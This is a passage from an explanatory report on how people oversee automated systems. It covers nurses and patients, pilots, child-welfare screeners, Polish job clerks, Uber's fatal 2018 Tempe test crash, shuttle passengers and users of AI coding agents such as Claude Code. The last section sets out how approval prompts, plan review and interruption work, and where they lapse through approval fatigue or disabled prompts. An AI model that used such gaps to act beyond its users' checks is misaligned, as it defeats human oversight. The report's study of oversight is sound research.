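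Independent checks are useful, but they don't always prevent loafing. A second nurse who works out the right dose before seeing the first nurse's answer can't copy it. The partners in the chemical-plant experiment couldn't see each other's checks either, yet they still loafed because they knew someone else was checking. Independence does more to prevent shared mistakes than loafing, especially when the two people use different information.

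It is unclear how far the laboratory results apply to real work. The students had little to lose by missing a failure, so they may have loafed more than a nurse or patient would. But *Lean back or lean in?* warns that people in a laboratory often feel observed, which could make them loaf less than they would at work.

A patient who shares the monitoring with a nurse is somewhat less prone to loafing, because the patient's own health is at stake and the two have different information. If the patient feels dizzy after a new dose, the readings may not show it, and the nurse won't find out unless the patient reports it.

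## Do users override more when they answer to a supervisor?

That depends on what the supervisor holds them accountable for. People who expect someone to judge the accuracy of their decisions tend to catch more of an automated system's errors. If they have to justify a decision only when they override the system, they have a reason to accept its output, but researchers have rarely measured how much this reduces overriding.

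In the clinic example, the nurse asks the patient to account for what they did with each plan. If she asks only about skipped doses, the patient can avoid an awkward conversation by taking whatever the software prescribes. Most of the research concerns people at work, such as pilots and welfare officials, who have more to fear from a supervisor than a patient does from a nurse.

### Answering for accuracy

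*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested students on a simulated flying task with an imperfect automated aid. Some students were accountable for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or how well they tracked a target. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable for anything. Accountability for response times or tracking did not reduce these errors.

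This makes sense because comparing the aid's instructions with the gauges takes time and draws attention from the target. Students judged on speed or tracking therefore have a reason to skip it. Similarly, a hospital that assesses nurses on how quickly they clear alerts might encourage them to accept whatever the software recommends.

The result was less clear among professionals. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable in a flight simulator and found no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had also emphasised perceived accountability.

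The link between the pilots' sense of accountability and their checking is weaker evidence than the student experiment, because the researchers found it only when they looked back through the data. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments more, without either causing the other. The experimenter's instructions may also have added little because the pilots already felt responsible for the aircraft.

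Wilkins notes in a thesis on accountability and automation that most research on accountability has looked at how people deal with each other. But the student result fits the earlier finding that partners stopped slacking when they expected individual feedback. Together, these findings suggest that a supervisor can improve checking by assessing each person's decisions, at least among people who don't already feel responsible for their decisions.

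### Being watched while working

A supervisor may also affect people just by being there. Psychologists have studied this with vigilance tasks, in which a person watches for rare signals over a long period and usually gets worse at spotting them. These tasks are relevant because a user has to notice a failure before correcting it, though they don't involve overriding automation.

In *Effects of Authoritarianism on Vigilance Performance* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963), National Guard trainees watched a panel of lights for more than two hours and reported when one failed to come on in sequence. Some worked alone, while others knew that an officer or sergeant would visit from time to time. The supervised trainees were about 34% more accurate on average, and more than twice as accurate by the end. Military trainees may have had unusually strong reasons to impress a superior, so the effect could be smaller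 elsewhere.

More recent experiments suggest that the observer's role matters. Claypoole and Szalma (2017), in *Examining social facilitation in vigilance*, found that people made fewer false alarms and responded faster with a supervisory figure present. Claypoole and Szalma (2018), in *Facilitating Sustained Attention*, compared an observer who evaluated participants with a person who was merely present. Participants made significantly fewer false alarms with the evaluating observer than when working alone, but the mere presence of another person did not significantly improve performance.

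People who raise fewer false alarms don't necessarily catch more faults. Suppose a worker sees 200 readings, 10 of which show a fault. Alone, she reports seven of the faults and raises 19 false alarms. With a supervisor watching, she raises only nine false alarms. If she still reports seven faults, she has become better at telling faults from normal readings. If she reports only five, she may just have become more reluctant to speak up in front of her boss.

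A supervisor who makes people cautious in this way would reduce unnecessary overrides, but also some necessary ones. The main gains Claypoole and Szalma report are fewer false alarms and faster responses, so their work is better evidence that supervision prevents needless interventions than that it helps people catch failures. The sessions may also have been too short to show how long the effect lasts. *The Vigilance Decrement and Social Facilitation* describes an experiment of this kind in which 42 students did a 24-minute task.

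Many employers now use software to monitor their staff, which *Understanding Human Performance and Social Presence* (Claypoole, 2018) treats as another form of social presence. In an older data-entry experiment, reported in *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Social Context* (Aiello and Kolb, 1995), skilled workers entered more when monitored electronically, and less skilled workers entered less. Typing is very different from judging whether a machine is wrong, but the result is a reason not to assume that monitoring will make a new employee more careful.

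### When a supervisor has to approve the override

Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening software's mistakes, and they needed a supervisor's approval for some of those overrides. The county introduced the software in August 2016. It uses public records to estimate the risk that the authorities will remove a child from the home and the risk that someone will call the hotline about the child again. It turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score on the call.

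If any child has a score of 18 or more for removal from the home, the tool marks the call as a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still override this by deciding not to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no choice about those. A software fault made the study unusually informative. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes showed scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later recalculated what it should have shown.

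| Calls | Investigated | Not investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool: calls it would have marked mandatory | 58% | 42% |
| With the tool: calls it should have marked mandatory | 71% | 29% |
| With the tool: calls it did mark mandatory | 66% | 34% |
| With the tool: calls it marked mandatory by mistake | 57% | 43% |

Workers and their supervisors therefore overrode about a third of the mandatory labels, and a larger share of the mistaken ones. The override rates for correct and mistaken labels must differ by somewhat more than the 9 points between the last two rows, because the 66% figure includes the mistaken labels.

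Workers also resisted scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated and around 30% of the others. After the investigations, the agency offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15% of those in the second. This suggests the workers picked out families with greater needs.

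Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear pattern of such corrections only among the highest displayed scores. Many of those calls required a supervisor's approval to override the tool, so this requirement clearly did not put a complete stop to corrections.

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that humans in the loop can protect people from faulty algorithms. That seems right for this hotline, but the workers may not have realised that any score was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up records of the family's history themselves. A worker who ignored the score and relied on those records would have produced much the same pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so newer staff might do worse.

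The study also does not show that workers were right about the children. A score counts as "mistaken" if it differs from what the model should have displayed, but the model could be wrong about a family even when the software worked properly.

### Did the need for approval discourage overrides?

Workers investigated 58% of high-risk calls before the tool arrived and 71% after. The share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%, so they hadn't simply become more cautious overall. But the county introduced the score and the approval rule at the same time. Workers may have investigated more high-risk calls because they found the score persuasive, because asking a supervisor was a nuisance, or both.

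The tool's design could help separate these explanations. Workers see the higher of the two kinds of score, but only the removal score triggers the approval rule, so two calls can both display 19 when only one needs approval. Researchers could compare calls that display the same score but have removal scores of 17 and 18. These families should be similar, so a sudden rise in investigations at 18 would point to the approval rule or the "mandatory" label. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't report this comparison, and it wouldn't distinguish the label's effect from the rule's.

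The records show which calls went uninvestigated, but the published figures don't separate cases where workers never asked for approval from cases where supervisors refused it. Supervisors might therefore deserve some of the credit for rejecting mistaken labels. Workers could have asked for approval equally often whether the label was right or wrong, and the results would look the same if supervisors approved requests more readily when it was wrong.

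In a later study, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed workers who used the tool. They found that organisational pressures, incentives and workers' own knowledge of a case affected how much workers relied on the tool. This makes a deterrent effect more plausible, but interviews can't show how many overrides such an effect prevented.

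*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) found that the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children. Workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%. If a rule discourages overrides, it may therefore widen racial disparities as well as reduce accuracy.

### Polish job centres

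Clerks at Polish job centres overrode their software far less often. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used it to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. The software scored 24 pieces of information, most of which a clerk entered during an interview. The clerk could accept the result without giving a reason but had to justify changing it.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics in which clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which draws on interviews and the labour ministry's evaluations, puts the rate below 4%.

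According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks worried about repercussions from supervisors if they overrode the system and somebody later questioned the decision. But the main reason they didn't override was that they lacked the time to consider cases in detail. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also point to electronic surveillance, local management and working conditions. *How Context Matters*, a later article on the same system, adds that staff's professional background and the technology itself affected oversight.

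In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of job centres considered the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted to change it. A manager who looked only at how rarely the clerks overrode the software might have missed this dissatisfaction.

The rate also misses concealed disagreement, because some clerks influenced the result by changing what they entered. One question asked for the person's main obstacle to finding work, and the clerk had plenty of room for judgement in matching the reply to one of 22 set answers. Suppose a clerk openly changes three results in 100 and, in another ten cases, adjusts the answers until the software gives the group she wants. Her recorded override rate is 3%, but she has departed from the software's original result in 13% of cases. Requiring justification may therefore hide some overrides without preventing them.

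It is also hard to say how often the clerks should have overridden the software. The ministry tuned the scoring to put about 60% of people in the middle group and 20% in each of the others, and later changed these targets to 70% and 15%. It did not check statistically whether the groups matched what people needed. Without an independent measure of need, the software's error rate is unknown, so it can't be compared with the clerks' 4%.

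Allegheny's workers overrode about a third of mandatory labels even though they needed approval, but that rate isn't directly comparable with the Polish one, because it covers only the calls that the tool rated most serious, while the Polish rate covers everyone. Before they had the tool, Allegheny's workers had also declined to investigate 42% of similar calls, so they were already used to screening many of them out. The comparison still shows that having to involve a supervisor doesn't necessarily push overrides close to zero. Time, access to the original records and experience of deciding without the software may matter at least as much.

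### What a low override rate can and can't reveal

The rate at which users override a system does not show how well they judge its recommendations. Spain's VioGén system, which helps police assess the risk of repeated domestic violence, is an example. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* reports an external audit which found that officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time. It adds that the EU's data protection supervisor accepts that this could reflect justified trust, but that the figure also raises doubts about how much independent judgement officers exercise. Officers could be catching every error if the system is wrong in 5% of cases, but if it is wrong in 20%, they are missing at least three-quarters of its errors.

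Even a rate that is clearly too low doesn't show that people fear having to justify themselves. They might be short of time, unaware of the errors or convinced that the software knows best. A simple calculation shows what fear of justification would add. Suppose a worker faces a yes/no decision and wants to avoid blame. Let p be the chance, in her view, that the software is wrong. Let F be the blame she expects for following it when it is wrong, O the blame for overriding it when it is right, and J the cost of writing a justification. She should override only if:

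p > (O + J) / (O + F)

If both mistakes bring equal blame and no justification is needed, the user overrides whenever she thinks the software is more likely wrong than right. If each mistake brings 1 unit of blame and writing a justification for an override is as bad for her as 0.2 units, she needs to be at least 60% sure the software is wrong. If a mistaken override brings 3 units and a mistaken acceptance still brings 1, the threshold is 75% without the justification and 80% with it.

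The calculation also shows why deterring overrides isn't always harmful: workers first give up the ones they feel least sure about. In the Zurich experiment, where people's frequent changes did slightly more harm than good, a small deterrent might have improved accuracy, provided people's confidence was a good guide to when they were right. That possible benefit wouldn't excuse a system in which workers can see a serious error but stay quiet because they expect more blame for acting than for going along.

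To measure the deterrent, researchers would need to vary only the demand for justification. They could give child-welfare workers identical past cases, some with scores known to be wrong, and randomly assign the workers to three groups. The first group would never have to give reasons, the second would give reasons only for overriding, and the third would give reasons for every decision. If the second group overrode less than the first, the demand for justification would be the likely cause. The third group would help show whether workers are deterred by the effort of giving reasons or by having to give them only for overrides.

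The rule would be useful if the second group made fewer mistaken overrides and just as many correct ones. If both kinds fell equally, the supervisor would only be discouraging overrides in general. A further version could replace the written reason with a supervisor's approval and record every request, including those the supervisor turned down. The Allegheny figures lack this record, so they can't show whether an override is missing because the worker was reluctant to ask or because the supervisor refused.

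## What happens in automated vehicles when the supervisor is on board, remote or absent?

A supervisor on board can fail to override an automated vehicle even when she has the controls in front of her and enough time to use them, as happened in 2018 when a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The evidence on passengers is thinner. Riders in a simulator trusted a human driver more than an automated one, and passengers on a Berlin shuttle often pressed the emergency button to see what it did. Neither result shows whether people are quicker to stop a vehicle when its supervisor is on board, remote or absent.

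### A test driver who wasn't watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road. Hers was the first death in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

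Uber's test car could steer, brake and change lanes by itself on a mapped route. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so she was on the loop. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars a few months earlier, which made her both the system's user and its only supervisor on board. She could easily override the automation, because it switched off as soon as she braked, steered or accelerated. Uber told its operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake.

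The car's data and a camera facing the operator recorded the last six seconds.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a bend and predicts that the "vehicle" will stay in the next lane | Still looking down |
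| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but holds off braking for one second and gives no alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automation switches off | Starts to steer left |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which operators log unusual events, but the tablet's records showed no interaction.

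She still responded to an alert about 19 minutes before the crash, taking control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. But she missed the later failure, which she had to notice without a warning.

When the car came out of the bend, the pedestrian was in plain view about 243 feet ahead, under streetlights. Full braking would have stopped the car in 2.1 seconds, so the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver needed to brake within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. This estimate seems cautious, because a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. By that reasoning, the driver could have waited roughly 2.6 seconds.

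The visibility evidence slightly overstates how easily a driver could have seen the pedestrian, which favors the automation's critics. A police officer who drove the same car towards a stand-in pedestrian could see the person from 637 feet away, but was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for. Even so, a driver watching the road would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, as the NTSB concluded.

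### The missing warnings and brakes

Uber's system could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It also discarded its record of an object's movement whenever it reclassified the object. It classified the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn, so it repeatedly lost its record of where she was heading.

Uber deliberately delayed braking by one second because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. If the car still couldn't avoid a collision within the system's braking limits, the system slowed it gradually instead of braking as hard as it could. Uber was therefore relying on the operator to act during the delay, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began. An alert at that moment would have left her only 1.2 seconds to look up,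 understand the danger and respond.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency brakes, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, giving the operator, by a rough calculation, a little over a second to start braking. If she had done nothing, automatic braking would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others.

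Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a British research group, Thatcham Research, staged the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy. The Volvo system either avoided the dummy or slowed the car significantly.

### Was it complacency?

The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It cited research showing that people get worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the automation driving, so she had good reason to expect another uneventful trip.

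She was certainly monitoring the car less than its error rate warranted. But watching television also broke a company rule and could have got her fired, and people use phones in ordinary cars too. We can't tell from one driver's behaviour how much of the problem came from the automation. She was not the only operator to break the rules, which gives the NTSB's explanation some support. Uber identified 18 operators who broke its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though managers seldom checked the videos.

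Uber employed 16 supervisors for 254 operators in Tempe, or about one for every 16. The supervisors had video of each operator but usually watched it only after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber's supervision was therefore close to nominal. The experiments on accountability suggest that checking each person's monitoring can help, but they don't suggest that recording video helps if nobody reviews it.

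### Would a second operator have helped?

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other sat beside them with a laptop, following the car's path and logging unusual events. Uber merged the jobs after it introduced the tablet, which made logging simpler. Merging them let the company put more cars on the road. The operator in the crash had started her training as the second person and began working alone in October 2017.

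The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator took away a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do. It suggested that a second operator could have spotted the hazard, acted to prevent the crash, or reminded the driver of her responsibilities.

The reminder is the most convincing of these benefits. A colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed a television show playing for about 40 minutes, and the driver might never have started it with someone watching. It is less certain that the colleague would have spotted the pedestrian. The second operator's job had involved looking at a laptop, and people who share a monitoring task often check less than they would alone. The colleague would also have had only a few seconds to see the woman and warn the driver.

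A single crash can't show how much removing the second person raised the risk. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, so a fatal failure on it was rare, and a fair comparison would require knowing how many of those trips had one operator or two. Recorded phone violations are a poor substitute because a driver working alone has nobody beside them to report a violation, so reports could fall while violations rose.

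It is also impossible to tell from Uber's later safety record how much a second operator contributed to safety, because Uber introduced other safeguards at the same time. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber brought back the second operator as a backup monitor of the road. But it also kept Volvo's warning and braking systems switched on, cut the maximum speed from 45 to 25 mph and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

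The camera may be the better remedy for this failure because it reacts to the driver's inattention while there is still time to correct it. A second person can do more, such as notice that the car is behaving oddly, but also needs to stay alert.

### Who took the blame?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of protection against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

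The NTSB works to prevent accidents and does not assign fault or legal liability. Insurance Journal reported in November 2019 that prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge the operator.

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses it to describe how people may hold someone responsible for an automated system's action when that person had limited control over it. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a moral crumple zone the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. John Naughton applied the term to Uber's safety driver in an Observer column that he posted on his blog, Memex.

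The term only partly fits the Tempe crash. The operator had working brakes and enough time to use them, so she had more control than someone who has to take over a failing machine at the last second. But she did not control the conditions that made her failure so dangerous. Uber had disabled the other safeguards, left her alone in the car and rarely checked whether she was watching. The NTSB observed that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

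It is therefore reasonable to hold the operator responsible for watching television and Uber responsible for building a system in which one person's distraction could kill someone. Blaming only the operator would also encourage the wrong remedy, because a more conscientious replacement would still have a job that most people would do badly after enough uneventful trips.

### A steward the passengers didn't know about

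Unlike test drivers, passengers are not hired to watch the vehicle, and they may have no brake or steering wheel. On the shuttle in *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles*, the main way to intervene was an emergency stop button.

The study took place on an office campus in Berlin, where the shuttle averaged 10 km/h on a 1.5-kilometre route shared with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The shuttle had to carry a safety steward who could intervene. The researchers thought a visible steward might make people feel safer than they would in a driverless vehicle, so they introduced the steward as someone taking notes. The 119 participants rode alone or in small groups on 62 trips, which lasted 37 minutes on average.

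Passengers were not very worried. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 6 (extremely), their average worry was 1.68 for their own safety and 2.57 for other road users. Some doubted that they would feel as safe at higher speeds in normal traffic.

Someone pressed the emergency button on 28 of the 62 trips (45%). This rate is weak evidence of how often people would stop a shuttle that worried them, because the interviewer had invited passengers to press the button if they wished, and those who did said they wanted to see how the shuttle would react. The rate is also per trip, and trips averaged about two participants, so as few as 28 of the 119 participants may have pressed the button.

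The researchers also suggest that passengers may have pressed because they saw nobody supervising the shuttle and so felt partly responsible for it. If so, removing a visible steward could make people more ready to intervene. This is plausible, and some participants did remark on the absence of a driver. But the study had no comparison group with a visible steward, so curiosity explains the result just as well.

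An emergency button doesn't necessarily make people feel in control either. One passenger became nervous when the shuttle approached a couple walking in front of it and said "we don't have control over it", although the button was within the passengers' reach. The passenger may have forgotten the button or thought it was for passengers' own emergencies, not for danger to people outside.

Passengers could have seen through the disguise when the steward removed obstacles, such as parked bicycles, or steered around them. The interviewer was also present throughout, so nobody rode without a person connected to the project. Participants had previously joined car-sharing or electric-vehicle projects, or had signed up to a group for people who wanted to ride in an automated vehicle. More nervous passengers might have used the button differently.

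### Three passengers and a button that doesn't stop the car

A virtual-reality experiment from 2026, *When Three Share the Ride*, compared automated driving with human driving more directly. Thirty-six people aged 18 to 30 took four simulated ten-minute trips in groups of three. On two trips the car drove itself, and on the other two a member of the group drove. For each kind of driving, one trip was routine and the other included a roadblock and an overturned car.

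Participants held down a button whenever they lost trust in the car or driver, and released it when their trust returned. The button had no effect on the car, so pressing it only reported distrust and did not override anything. People may report distrust more readily than they would stop a car on a motorway.

| Trip | Time holding the button | Estimate for people able to press | Trust score (1–7) |
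|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, routine | 5.57% | 5.57% | 3.71 |
| Automated, with hazards | 2.51% | 2.51% | 4.10 |
| Human driver, routine | 1.55% | 2.3% | 4.54 |
| Human driver, with hazards | 1.16% | 1.7% | 4.67 |

On the routine automated trip, people held the button for about 33 seconds out of ten minutes, significantly longer than on any other trip. The other three trips did not differ significantly from each other. On the questionnaire, people trusted human driving more overall, rating it 4.60 on average, compared with 3.90 for automated driving.

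The third column corrects the averages for human driving, which are probably too low. Drivers couldn't press the button, but the reported statistics imply that the researchers included all 36 people in every condition. If they counted the 12 drivers as never pressing it, they lowered those averages by a third. After the correction, the automated trip with hazards looks much like the trips with a human driver, but the routine automated trip still differs from them.

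Politeness could also have lowered the figures for human driving. The driver was another participant, sometimes a friend, and passengers may have hesitated to register distrust of someone sitting next to them. They had no such reason to hesitate when the software was driving. Some groups also discussed whether to press, so the presses were not entirely individual judgements.

Surprisingly, people objected more on the routine automated trip than on the one with hazards. The researchers suggest that passengers had more attention to spare for questioning the car's decisions when nothing urgent was happening. The simulation may have given them plenty to question, since they complained that the automated car went round in circles, stopped without explanation and didn't use its turn signals. The researchers did not record the car's exact position, so they couldn't match each press precisely to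 what the car had just done.

The button seems to measure something close to trust. People who held it longer reported less trust on the questionnaire, with a correlation of −0.41. The researchers say the correlation covers only the automated trips, but those would provide 72 observations, and the reported statistics correspond to 120. Adding the 24 passengers from each of the two trips with a human driver gives 120, so the calculation probably included every trip. If so, part of the correlation may come from the difference between the two kinds of trip, since people reported less trust and pressed the button more in the automated car.

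Not pressing the button was harder to interpret, because some participants who didn't press it seemed resigned or disengaged rather than confident. A shuttle company that counted only button presses could mistake such passengers for satisfied customers.

The human in the experiment drove the car, so the results don't show what happens when a human supervises an automated one. A driver makes every decision, whereas a steward may sit still for the whole trip. Passengers might find a steward just as reassuring as a driver, or they might wonder whether the steward was paying attention.

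### When the supervisor is somewhere else

A vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat may still have human help. Brandt, Wilbrink and Oehl (2024), in *Transparent internal human-machine interfaces in highly automated shuttles*, distinguish two kinds of remote operation. In remote driving, a person may do all the driving from a distance. In remote assistance, the vehicle does almost everything, and a person helps only with situations it can't handle. The assistant might, for example, suggest a route around an obstacle or let the vehicle cross a lane marking it would normally obey.

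Remote assistance is cheaper because one person can help several vehicles without watching any of them constantly, but this makes the assistant more like someone on call than a supervisor. Uber's system in Tempe did not identify the emergency until 1.2 seconds before the crash, so a request to a remote assistant would have come far too late. Only people who are already watching can catch an error that the vehicle doesn't detect, and on a driverless shuttle these may be the passengers.

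Passengers may not realise that a remote operator is not necessarily watching their vehicle. If a company tells them that "a human operator supports this vehicle", they could reasonably imagine someone watching the road ahead on a screen. Even an operator who did watch, dividing their time equally between ten vehicles, would look at each one for only six seconds a minute. Passengers who relied on that operator to monitor the vehicle would have little actual supervision.

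When the vehicle can't continue safely, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which usually means stopping and waiting for help. Brandt and colleagues point out that this can unsettle passengers, because they can see no driver and the remote operator may be too busy to reassure them. An emergency stop button doesn't help at that point, since passengers might want to make the vehicle move or to get out.

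Brandt and colleagues tested whether better information would help by asking 49 people online to evaluate five versions of a display for a shuttle that had stopped in this way. The simplest version gave no explanation, while fuller versions added that the shuttle had detected an obstacle and asked technical assistance for help, and how long the delay might last. Participants' understanding of the situation differed significantly between versions. They were at home and had nothing to override, so the study can't show whether an explanation would make passengers more patient or keep them from getting out into traffic.

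### What robotaxi records could show

None of these three passenger studies compares how often people stop a vehicle with a steward on board, with a remote operator and with no supervisor. A steward's presence could make passengers either more or less likely to intervene. They might leave a problem to the steward, or find it easier to speak up with an employee beside them. With no steward in sight, they might feel more responsible, or assume that someone was watching remotely.

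A robotaxi company that operates some cars with a safety monitor on board and others with only remote assistance could test whether the monitor's presence affects passengers' willingness to stop the car. It could randomly assign passengers to one type of car or the other on the same routes, compare how often each group stopped the car, and use its video and driving data to judge whether each stop was necessary.

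The comparison would need many trips, because stops are probably rare when nobody has invited passengers to try the button. If passengers stopped the car on 2 trips in 1,000 with a monitor on board and on 4 in 1,000 without one, a study would need about 12,000 trips of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study of 62 shuttle trips is far too small for this, but a commercial service could collect the data during normal operation. It should analyse first trips separately, since new passengers may press the button just to see what happens.

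The company would also have to count spoken requests. A passenger worried about a cyclist can tell the safety monitor to stop the car, but has to press a button if no monitor is on board. If the company counted only button presses, a monitor would seem to make passengers less willing to intervene, even if they objected just as often.

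## How do people intervene when they supervise AI agents?

Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. In experiments, people supervising agents were quite willing to step in, but they missed many errors and sometimes spoiled correct plans. There is very little evidence on whether a second overseer changes how closely people check an agent's work.

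An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal by planning and carrying out many steps with tools. If someone asks it to book a trip, it might search for flights, read their calendar, fill in a form and pay. The user who sets the task is usually also the supervisor. An agent can go wrong at any step and carry the mistake into every later one, whereas a patient can judge a treatment plan as a whole.

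### Three ways to supervise an agent

With per-action approval, the agent stops before each action and the user allows or refuses it, so the user is in the loop. With plan approval, the user reviews the agent's plan, can edit it, and then monitors the work. A third arrangement lets the agent run without asking for approval while the user can interrupt, so the user is on the loop. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites the coding agent Devin as an example of plan approval and the "YOLO" mode of GitHub's Copilot CLI as an example of the third arrangement.

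Products often combine these approaches. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

Each arrangement helps with different errors. Per-action approval can stop a wrong payment but won't reveal one the agent failed to make. A user who reads the plan might spot the omission, but can't foresee that the agent will click on the wrong date. Interrupting works only if the user notices the problem in time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that cutting step-by-step supervision moves the work of checking elsewhere. Someone still has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, then check the result and repair any damage afterwards.

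### What users of a coding agent do

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files, but users can turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn takes about 45 seconds.

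These trends are compatible. A user who gets a prompt before each action can object by refusing it, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once the prompts are off, they can object only by interrupting. Experienced users may therefore override the agent less in total, even though they interrupt it more. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, so they refuse about 7%. If a turn had five prompts and each refusal was independent, users would refuse at least one in about 30% of turns, far more than the 9% of turns in which experienced users interrupt.

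The switch away from prompts probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose sessions with and without prompts have the same number of turns. For the switch alone to raise interruptions from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt about 1% of turns when they approve each action and about 21% when they don't. That gap is possible but very large. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also be better at sensing when to step in, or may set harder tasks that need more human input.

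The data can't show that experience causes either change, partly because experienced users may have differed from other users from the start. The figures, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time ran about five a day, and such heavy users may always have wanted the agent to work alone. Everyone also starts with prompts by default, so some of the shift may just be people changing a setting they never liked.

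Interventions can also fall over time. Among Anthropic's staff, they dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

All of this is Anthropic's account of its own product, and the company benefits if people let its agent do more. Anthropic also used Claude to classify why people interrupted. In 32% of cases they were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, which is little evidence that they had caught a mistake.

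The published figures don't show how many errors users let through, which is their biggest gap. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are monitoring actively, and that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. The first claim is plausible, and the second might be right but needs evidence about missed errors. The Decoder, a news site, read the same figures as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Interruptions nearly doubled, but the increase was only four in every 100 turns.

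### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic gives this as a reason for offering an alternative to manual approval. The 93% acceptance rate is only weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the actions may have been fine.

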